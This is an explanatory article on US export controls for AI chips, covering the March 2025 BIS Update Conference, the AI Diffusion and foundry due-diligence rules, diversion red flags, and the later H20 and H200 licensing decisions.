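# The 2025 BIS Update Conference and the Trump administration's enforcement of AI chip export controls

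## BIS and the AI chip rules in force before March 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, its best-known controls have covered exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, especially to China. BIS held its Update Conference in Washington on 18–20 March 2025, where officials of the second Trump administration, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, first jointly told exporters what they planned to do with these controls. Nearly all of the controls dated from the Biden administration, and two of the most far-reaching were barely two months old.

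### What BIS does, and what the conference is for

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most exports need no licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. An exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code (3A090 is the main one for AI chips) and a set of destinations that require a licence. The exporter also checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise, the exporter must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If BIS reviews an application under a "presumption of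 denial", it is likely to refuse it.

The EAR cover goods made in the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, the chip controls would have little effect, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has its chips made in Taiwan.

At the Update Conference, the officials who write and enforce these rules explain them to the people who must comply. Matthew Axelrod, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the 2024 audience in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024) that many of BIS's guidance documents came out of questions from companies, universities and trade associations. BIS calls the conference annual but held none between June 2022 and March 2024.

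Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then ran BIS, opened the 2024 meeting, the first held wholly in person since the pandemic. In *Keynote Remarks* (2024), he discussed Russia's war in Ukraine first and then China, promised to act with allies wherever possible, and said that "Export controls are a national security tool, not an economic protectionist tool." He also described an overstretched agency whose licence applications had doubled since 2012, to more than 40,000 a year, while its core budget had stayed flat after inflation. Axelrod, speaking a year after BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, announced letters to more than 20 American companies naming over 600 foreign parties that had continued to sell sensitive goods to Russia. Both speeches addressed AI and advanced chips, but their discussion of diversion focused on goods reaching Russia.

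### The chip controls from October 2022 to December 2024

BIS issued the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule created entry 3A090 and required a licence to send chips covered by that entry to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS cited military planning, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and mass surveillance as its reasons.

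The original control list entry covered a chip only if it had both high processing power and fast links to other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia avoided the restriction by cutting the link speed of its A100 and H100 chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and offered the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by measuring the chip's own computing power instead. Total processing performance (TPP) is, in the formula that the customs-services firm GOMSA (2026) reproduces from a later US tariff text:

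TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations gets the same score for both. The upper band of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine to match a large one. A lower band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips under looser terms.

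The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries beyond China. The requirement now depended partly on the nationality of the buyer's parent company, so a chip for a Chinese company's data centre needed a licence wherever the data centre was. BIS added five red flags, signs that oblige a seller to make inquiries before shipping.

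Companies had complained in their comments that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculation. It told those who wanted longer notice that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Nvidia designed another set of chips for China, including the H20, which Chinese customers could still buy when the March 2025 conference began.

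In December 2024, BIS placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it working, and on more of the equipment and software for making advanced chips. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools from other countries and issued further red flags. The Congressional Research Service counted 140 Chinese entities added to the Entity List.

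### The AI Diffusion Rule

Up to this point, a seller could send an AI chip to Malaysia or Poland without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent or other prohibited tie. On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence for 3A090.a chips to every destination, then relaxed the requirement according to the country. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the provisions described below therefore never bound anyone in practice.

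Commentators sort the countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would neither pass them on nor rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Tier 3.

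Everyone else was in Tier 2, and most of the rule's machinery concerned them. BIS would presume to approve licences until a country had received 790 million TPP in total over 2025–2027, and refuse them after that. To see what this means in hardware, take Nvidia's H100. Its published peak is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that already counts multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Dividing 790,000,000 by 15,832 gives roughly 49,900 chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, arrived at 49,901, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. The same division works for the rule's other limits:

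| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country that gave the US security assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One authorised data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

The last two rows belong to the "validated end user" scheme, under which BIS vets a data-centre operator once and then lets it import without individual licences. A company from outside Tier 1 could apply for a national authorisation for each country. A company from Tier 1 could apply for a universal authorisation and build almost anywhere outside Tier 3, if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies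 also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. A separate exception covered chips that manufacturers needed to develop and make products, to avoid disrupting supply chains.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for authorised companies did not count towards the country's cap. The 50,000-chip cap, which dominated discussion of the rule, therefore limited only buyers whom BIS had not vetted, and it gave them a strong reason to accept America's demanding security conditions. By 2027 a single authorised operator could have held more than six times its host country's whole allocation. To be authorised, applicants had to cut military ties, remove certain Chinese equipment from their supply chains and show how they could verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example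 by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could still store weights in most of the world if they met security requirements. BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published, and any closed model no more capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to the EAR. BIS placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet.

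BIS justified these rules by arguing that frontier models need very large clusters of chips, that such models could help their users build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It argued that requiring licences worldwide would show the government where the chips went. BIS set the allowances for authorised companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It accepted that buyers abroad needed chips for AI's benefits to spread, and that American firms needed to build abroad to stay ahead.

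Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was released, arguing that the government had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness by controlling technology already common around the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members on Russia's border, would bitterly resent being placed in the middle tier. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, observed that Singapore, a trusted partner, was in the same tier as Yemen. India was also in that tier.

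The dispute depends on what a Tier 2 buyer would do when refused. The caps push buyers towards secure data centres if there is no good alternative to Nvidia, and towards China if there is one. CSIS judged that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, was one to two generations behind and could not fill the gap in the short term. That supports the case for the rule only for the first few years, and countries plan their power supply and data centres further ahead than that. The complaint about ranking is harder to answer, because the rule gave Poland and Yemen the same starting allowance.

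### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule and how diversion works

Three days later, BIS addressed a different weakness, involving chip foundries. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may have no contractual right to examine the design files. A customer could therefore understate a chip's performance, or order lower-performance chips and have another firm package several into a product that exceeded the limits. The 2023 red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors did little to help because BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also cross the 3A090 threshold.

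The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that any logic chip made on a sufficiently advanced process falls under 3A090.a. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list (33 companies at the start, from Apple to Western Digital) or belongs to a class of authorised designers in trusted countries whose sales the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. It can also do so if a trusted packager states that the finished product has few enough transistors. BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows its own production process and can check a transistor count with the packager, but cannot easily verify a performance claim.

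Finished chips take another route. In general terms, and under the rules that applied before the Diffusion Rule, it runs like this:

1. A distributor or server maker sells chips to a company in a country that requires no licence. The buyer names a local data centre as the destination.
2. The buyer is in fact a shell company, a subsidiary with a hidden Chinese parent, or a trader who will resell to anybody.
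3. The servers change hands locally, perhaps several times. The original seller is not a party to these deals and may never hear of them.
4. A freight forwarder takes the goods to China, directly or through another port, under whatever description the last owner supplies.

If the first seller was deceived, its paperwork will look normal. The unlicensed export happens later, between parties the seller doesn't know, in a country where American agents have no police powers. BIS had about 150 enforcement agents in 2024 for more than 30 million export transactions a year, by Estevez's figures, and used computer systems from 2006 and 2008. The law also depends on what the seller knew. A seller who ignores a red flag risks penalties, but one who saw none is hard to punish, so a careless company has little reason to look closely. BIS asks foundries to look for ordinary signs, such as a freight forwarder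 listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. A Chinese developer may also need no shipment if it can rent time on chips in a data centre abroad.

### The change of government

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and signed a memorandum on trade policy the same day. It directed the Secretaries of State and Commerce to review the export control system, identify loopholes that let strategic technology reach rivals, and recommend ways to enforce the controls, including trade measures to induce other countries to comply. The memorandum thus linked export controls to trade pressure, ten months after Estevez had taken care to separate security from protectionism.

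At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Lutnick told senators that the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose AI model had just startled the American industry, had evaded the controls to get Nvidia chips. He said that controls without tariffs behind them were a game of whack-a-mole. His example was weaker than it sounded, because the Congressional Research Service identifies the H800 as a chip that DeepSeek used, and Nvidia could lawfully sell that chip to China until the 2023 rule took effect. The Senate confirmed Lutnick on 18 February.

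At first, the new administration kept the January rules in force. On 14 February, BIS published a correction to entry 3A090 in the Federal Register (2025) so that the entry's licence table matched the worldwide requirement. The new under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who had served in the Commerce Department during Trump's first term. Kessler appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 27 February, and the Senate confirmed him on 13 March, five days before the conference opened.

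## What officials said at the conference and to BIS staff in March 2025

Lutnick and Kessler opened the three-day conference on Tuesday 18 March. Global Relay's *Lutnick promises tougher export-control regime as BIS offers compliance tips* put the audience at about 1,000. In BIS's *Preliminary Agenda* (2025), a plenary on multilateral controls filled the second morning and a panel on enforcement the second afternoon, with smaller sessions on topics including semiconductors, space and end users. The official theme was "Partnerships in National and Global Security", according to BIS's *Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy* (2025). On 27 March Kessler spoke to BIS staff at a closed meeting, and some of what he said conflicted with what exporters had just heard. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, obtained a recording and published its account as *US to Shun Export Control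 Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties*.

### Lutnick's speech

Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* is the fullest press account of Lutnick's speech. He called BIS the "intellectual front line" of a fight between good and evil, described China as a relentless threat to the American way of life, and promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines for people who break the rules." None of the press or law-firm reports of the speech include a figure for the increase.

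BIS could fine companies more heavily under existing law by choosing bigger cases, counting more violations or giving smaller discounts in settlements. The maximum civil penalty for each violation was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's briefing *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). A company that illegally shipped $10 million of servers therefore risked a civil fine of up to $20 million for a single violation, and criminal charges if it had acted wilfully. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* later put civil and criminal penalties for calendar 2025 at about $324 million.

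Lutnick's main example was AI chips. "People took our chips and redirected them to China for money," he told the audience, in a line also quoted in Reuters' *Commerce chief seeks industry help to prevent China from getting US chips*. He added that the sums were sometimes small. A year earlier, officials had worried mostly about diversion to Russia. Lutnick asked companies to be "eyes and ears for BIS", in the words of Gibson Dunn's *BIS Update Conference Takeaways* (2025), co-written by Axelrod, who was by then in private practice. The request made sense because BIS had so few enforcement agents, and a distributor or freight forwarder will often see a strange order long before an agent does.

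The next day, a Commerce official, unnamed in Export Compliance Daily's *Official* (2025), gave exporters a more practical reason to report their own violations. The official said that penalties were often "way, way lower" for companies that do, and that most of the time they get only a warning letter. The official also said that BIS had discussed extending the five-year time limit on export cases. The newsletter WTTL (2025) reported that Congress had already lengthened the limit for sanctions violations, and that the Treasury had then required companies to keep records for ten years instead of five. More time would help with chip cases in particular, because resold servers can be slow to trace.

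Lutnick's most far-reaching proposal was to "try to bring export controls into those trade deals", so that partner countries would adopt licensing rules like America's. He asked whether they would "sell their soul" to buy something more cheaply. One practical argument for this is that a local export law would let police in a transit country act where American agents cannot. But a government that brings its controls into trade negotiations may be pressed to give some of them up. Jeff Bialos, a Washington trade lawyer, had raised this concern in February, asking in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) whether trade reciprocity would now affect licensing decisions that had generally rested on national security.

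### The claim about DeepSeek

Lutnick cited DeepSeek as proof that China was getting American chips illegally. He asked whether anyone in the room believed the "nonsense" that the company had built its model without them, and called the idea "a load of baloney."

DeepSeek had not made that claim. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nobody disputed that DeepSeek used American-designed chips, but it was unclear whether it had broken the law to get them. Its use of H800s does not settle the question, because they could be bought legally until late 2023. In January 2025, Nvidia said DeepSeek had used computing power that fully complied with the export controls.

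Later allegations were more specific. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips whose export to China was by then restricted. That number doesn't establish smuggling, because Chinese companies had bought some of the restricted models lawfully. In June a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that DeepSeek had large volumes of the H100 and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls. If true, this would be much stronger evidence of smuggling, because the H100 had been under the controls since 2022. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The official released no documents to support the charge, and Nvidia, which loses sales when controls tighten, had a commercial interest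 in denying it. Press reports of Nvidia chips reaching China through nearby countries make Lutnick's accusation plausible, but they don't show that DeepSeek was the buyer. Lutnick presented the accusation as obvious, though officials had not demonstrated it in public.

### Enforcement priorities on the panels

AI chips took up a smaller share of the panels than of Lutnick's speech. Most of the available detail about the panels comes from law firms, which have some incentive to persuade clients that enforcement will be severe, but their accounts agree on the main points. BIS's enforcement leaders named quantum computing, AI, hypersonic weapons and semiconductors as priorities, along with any buyer or use connected to foreign military or intelligence services. Gibson Dunn reported that these officials ranked China and Iran as the top threats.

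On Iran, BIS promised to work with the Department of Justice on prosecutions to support the "maximum pressure" policy that Trump had ordered in February. Speakers cited American parts in Iranian drones and other weapons recovered from battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to conference notes by Foley Hoag lawyers on Mondaq (2025). Officials were less clear about Russia. One enforcement official said BIS was "working at 100 miles an hour" to counter Russian procurement, but the Gibson Dunn lawyers heard little about concrete plans from BIS or the Departments of State, Defense and Treasury. The Foley Hoag lawyers understood this to be because policy would depend on the negotiations over Ukraine.

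Lutnick used "diversion" to mean advanced chips going into China, while the diversion slide in BIS's *China Workshop* covers low-tech, widely sold components made with US technology that China supplies to North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. The red flags that BIS taught at the workshop are useful for detecting both kinds. They include a telephone code that does not match the buyer's country, an address close to that of a party on the Entity List, a vague description of what the goods are for, an inconvenient shipping route, and a chain of freight forwarders and trading companies that hides the destination. BIS also warned about Hong Kong buyers that exist only through a "company secretary", a firm that can provide a registered address for a business with no real presence in the city.

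Because of such buyers, BIS had begun in July 2024 to add high-risk addresses, as well as named companies, to the Entity List. A trader can register a new shell company faster than BIS can list the old one, but a new company at a listed address also needs a licence. Within days of the conference, BIS added over 80 parties to the list in two rounds. Cleary Gottlieb noted that most were in China and that the reasons included work on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, asked BIS to reverse the decision, according to Export Compliance Daily.

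Officials also said that BIS now checked every foreign party to a licence application against intelligence data, and they presented this as entirely new. The check should catch a front company whose paperwork looks normal, but it cannot help when the seller needs no licence and so never applies for one.

### What BIS taught about chips

BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, presented by engineers and rule-writers, covered at length how a chip factory can show that its product falls outside the controls. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a trusted packager's statement is enough if the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product contains no high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The higher ceilings leave some room for ordinary chips to gain transistors, but exclude chips with the memory that AI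 processors need.

The presenters also explained why BIS had defined advanced memory twice in two months. BIS wanted to restrict supplies to Chinese factories capable of making high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024 it set the limits at a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 it changed them to 0.0026 and 0.20, which also covers factories with older technology. BIS then needed to distinguish HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, from other products, so it added a test that counts the vertical wires running through each die to link the layers of stacked memory. A die with more than 3,000 of these wires now qualifies as advanced whatever its density.

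Another slide concerned buyers who describe one factory as separate facilities. If a customer's building is connected to one that produces advanced chips, the seller must treat the two as a single facility unless BIS advises otherwise.

### The allied speakers' case for joint controls

Officials from the European Commission, Japan and South Korea spoke on a panel with an American counterpart on 19 March. The agenda listed Denis Redonnet, a deputy director general for trade at the Commission, and Katsuro Igari and Sungyeol Kim, directors general from the Japanese and South Korean trade ministries. According to the Foley Hoag lawyers' account on Mondaq, the panel argued that export controls work best when several countries impose them, because buyers can otherwise turn to countries with looser rules. The American speaker agreed. Elsewhere at the conference, BIS officials and panellists from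 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also stressed multilateral enforcement.

BIS's semiconductor slides support the panel's argument. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools but exempted most shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, unless the exporter is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Japanese and Dutch firms make some of the industry's most important tools. The United States therefore relied on the exporting countries' own controls for the exempt shipments.

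### The AI Diffusion Rule and the licensing pause

The semiconductor deck opens with a table of four rules: corrections to the chip controls from April 2024, new controls on quantum and chipmaking items from September 2024, the December 2024 rule on tools and memory, and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule, although its compliance date was only eight weeks away. A later slide refers to the rule indirectly, by listing changes to two licence exceptions that the rule had created. The China workshop deck does not name it either.

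No press, law-firm or training-company report of the conference mentions a speaker addressing the AI diffusion rule. The closest remark is in Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which paraphrases a Commerce official as saying in March that it was too early to tell what the administration would do, but does not give the occasion. Kessler had told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule and would review it. The missing line in a table is not further evidence of the administration's plans, because BIS may have covered the rule in another session or may have had nothing to announce.

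Exporters were also waiting for licences. In early February BIS had told its licensing officers to "hold without action" all new applications filed after the 5th, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that its sources denied any formal hold. They said James Rockas, then acting head of BIS, had asked to review licences, so officers had set some aside in the meantime. BIS made no public statement, and experienced trade lawyers could not remember anything similar.

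Rockas had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for the federal government that called for far wider export controls on China. A former senior official complained to members of the Senate Banking Committee that, in violation of the Export Control Reform Act, staff were printing out applications that the agencies had already agreed on so that Rockas could decide them personally. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that allegation and the partial end of the pause. Some applications began to move in late February, around the time Robert Burkett replaced Rockas as acting head. Lawyers believed BIS was still holding the sensitive ones, such as those for sending advanced technology to China.

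Neither Lutnick nor Kessler mentioned any of this on the first morning, lawyers in the audience noted in Buchanan's *Secretary Lutnick Addresses Industry at BIS Update Conference* (2025). Less senior officials told exporters that the pause would ease and decisions would start to come in the following weeks. Days later BIS reinstated the pause, according to four people who spoke to Export Compliance Daily. The officials who gave the assurance may not have known this would happen. Two BIS employees said in Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025) that Trump's appointees were keeping career staff out of most detailed policy discussions, including those about the licence review.

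### Kessler's meeting with BIS staff

At a closed meeting on 27 March, Kessler repeated Lutnick's promise on enforcement to his staff and strengthened it, saying, "Sometimes I use the word massive". He set out the rest of his programme there rather than at the conference. He wanted BIS to concentrate on high-value cases, withdraw from established forums with allies and limit its contact with exporters. He also warned that staffing might change. A BIS spokesperson did not comment on the recording.

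Kessler had in mind cases involving Chinese companies operating outside China and companies diverting controlled technology to the country. Iran was also a priority, and he promised to support good cases in other areas. An agency with few agents can deter more people with one very large penalty than with many small ones, provided that exporters hear about it. But some of the people Lutnick had complained about were moving chips for "not that much money", and small traders like these may never produce a high-value case.

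Kessler told staff that "the TTC is like a curse word", referring to the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials had discussed export controls under Biden. He also wanted to put less effort into the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export control group in which Russia can veto new controls. He estimated America's technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and refused to spend 12 of them in talks. BIS would instead decide what it wanted from each ally and "go and get it", with a plan ready in case the ally refused.

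Exactly a month earlier, Kessler (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, had told the Senate Banking Committee that "diplomacy and international cooperation are an important element of effective export controls" and that it was critical to engage with allies. The statements do not flatly contradict each other, since pressing Japan or the Netherlands for a particular control is a form of engagement, and Kessler had not promised senators a particular forum. But a senator who read the testimony would probably not have expected him to end BIS's work in the council, and neither would the European official who had taken part in the plenary eight days before the staff meeting. In early April, the European Commission had still received no official notice of the change, a spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily.

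Barath Harithas, a fellow at CSIS, doubted that the forceful approach would work. He argued in Export Compliance Daily that the United States can extend the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch tools, but that the rule "only works if allies agree to it" and that sanctions against friendly governments are not a credible alternative. He also thought it was a bad time to abandon talks, since Malaysia and Singapore had recently promised to watch more closely for diverted goods. The administration did continue some talks. American officials met Japanese and Dutch representatives that spring to discuss export controls and expected to meet again.

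The instruction about industry is also hard to reconcile with the conference, where Lutnick had asked companies to "partner" with BIS. Kessler told staff that communication with outsiders should be "very cabined-in". They could discuss a pending licence application with the applicant but should keep other contact to a minimum, because BIS would be deliberating on matters that could move markets. That is a reasonable worry for an agency whose decisions affect Nvidia's share price, but BIS also learns from exporters which foreign products could replace American ones and what problems a draft rule would cause. Several compliance officers said they could no longer get answers from their usual contacts, while some trade lawyers noticed no difference and read the order as covering only future policy. Kessler himself held several meetings with companies in his first weeks.

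He praised the administration's drive for efficiency, mentioned the Department of Government Efficiency, which was then cutting the federal workforce, and told employees that changes might come. But he also thought BIS was too small for the importance of its work and needed better computer systems. The administration had just announced a $20 million cut to BIS's funding. Axelrod expected BIS to be aggressive but considered its resources "the bigger question mark than the policy direction", because large cases need experienced agents and analysts.

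## Changes to the chip rules from April 2025 to November 2026

On 9 April 2025, three weeks after the conference, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,368, half the 3A090.a threshold, and it also passes the density test. But it has fast memory, which is very important for running trained AI models. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers.

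BIS imposed the requirement by letter. Such a letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it, so BIS could later change or drop the requirement without publishing a rule.

### The announcements of 13 May 2025

On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler promised a new strategy that would share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. BIS said it would publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

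BIS issued three documents the same day, including one on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. General Prohibition 10, an existing provision of the EAR, bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item they know was produced or supplied in violation of export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably needed a US licence for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because their design or manufacture relied on American software or equipment, and had probably not obtained one. It said that any company that was offered these chips, in any country, should therefore confirm with the supplier that the necessary licences existed. In its first press release, BIS went further and said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risks, but China still protested that the guidance undermined the tariff truce the two countries had just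 reached in Geneva.

Another document concerned chips used to train AI models for Chinese parties. The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), restates that document's terms. A seller may need a licence to supply a cloud company that will train models for a firm headquartered in China or another Group D:5 country. A cloud company that already has the chips may need one before using them for such training, and so may an American who helps with it. These requirements apply only to those who know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover a Malaysian data centre that rented chips to a Chinese internet company for an ordinary chatbot. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for helping to train dangerous models even if they had broken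 no rule.

The rest of the guidance lists 11 new red flags for diversion. Several describe buyers who may have entered the market because of the controls, such as a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or whose orders rose sharply afterwards. Others concern a residential delivery address, a company with almost no online presence, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also told sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to get a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers.

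Many of these checks depend on the customer's answers, and a well-prepared front company can supply convincing ones. Answers about the data centre are harder to fake, because the servers cannot run in a building without enough power and cooling. BIS recommended site visits or independent auditors, and asked for extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and its cooling, 10 megawatts is enough for roughly 7,000 chips.

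None of this removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The rule had amended the EAR when BIS published it in January 2025, and only another published rule could reverse those amendments. In May 2025 BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, and exporters could rely on that promise for ordinary sales to Poland or India, but the regulations still required a licence for those sales. BIS had issued no replacement, so companies did not know what would come next.

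### Trade talks in 2025

Lutnick had promised in March to put export controls into trade deals, meaning that partners would adopt rules like America's. Malaysia came closest to doing this. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips from its territory, which gave its authorities a legal basis to stop the resale of servers. In its October trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them.

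In late May, BIS sent letters requiring licences for sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew them in early July, as part of an arrangement under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Officials had described the April restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip as a matter of national security. In mid-July, however, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said publicly that the chip was part of the deal over magnets.

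Lutnick also defended the sales by arguing that the H20 was much less capable than Nvidia's best chip and that Chinese developers who built on American technology would come to depend on it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 was better than any chip China could mass-produce. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, also opposed the decision. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Critics in both parties said the government should not accept money to relax a security control, and lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia gained less from the reversal than it had hoped.

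As with the AI Diffusion Rule, much depends on how soon Huawei can supply good chips in large numbers. CSIS's early 2025 judgment favours the objectors in the short term. Lutnick is arguing about a longer period, and he assumes that the Chinese government would let its companies remain dependent.

BIS continued to tighten other rules. *News and Updates* (BIS, 2026) records that in August 2025 the agency ended an arrangement that had let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their factories in China without licences. BIS planned to grant licences for what the existing factories needed to operate, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

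A month later BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed parties. Previously, a listed firm could set up a subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS noticed. Under the new rule, sales to the subsidiary automatically required a licence, as did sales to a joint venture in which two listed firms each held a quarter. Significant minority ownership by a listed party became a red flag. Of the 2025 measures, this one best matched the enforcement aims announced in March, because it moved the work of finding hidden buyers from BIS, a small agency, to the sellers.

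The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. The two governments reached an agreement when Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its new controls for a year, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Exporters, who had just begun to trace their customers' shareholders, no longer needed a licence solely because of who those shareholders were.

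### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times the peak processing performance and more and faster memory. The H200 matches the H100's peak processing performance of about 15,832 TPP, and BIS had designed its October 2022 controls to keep chips of the H100's class out of China.

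BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Applicants had to show that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The text in the Federal Register limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

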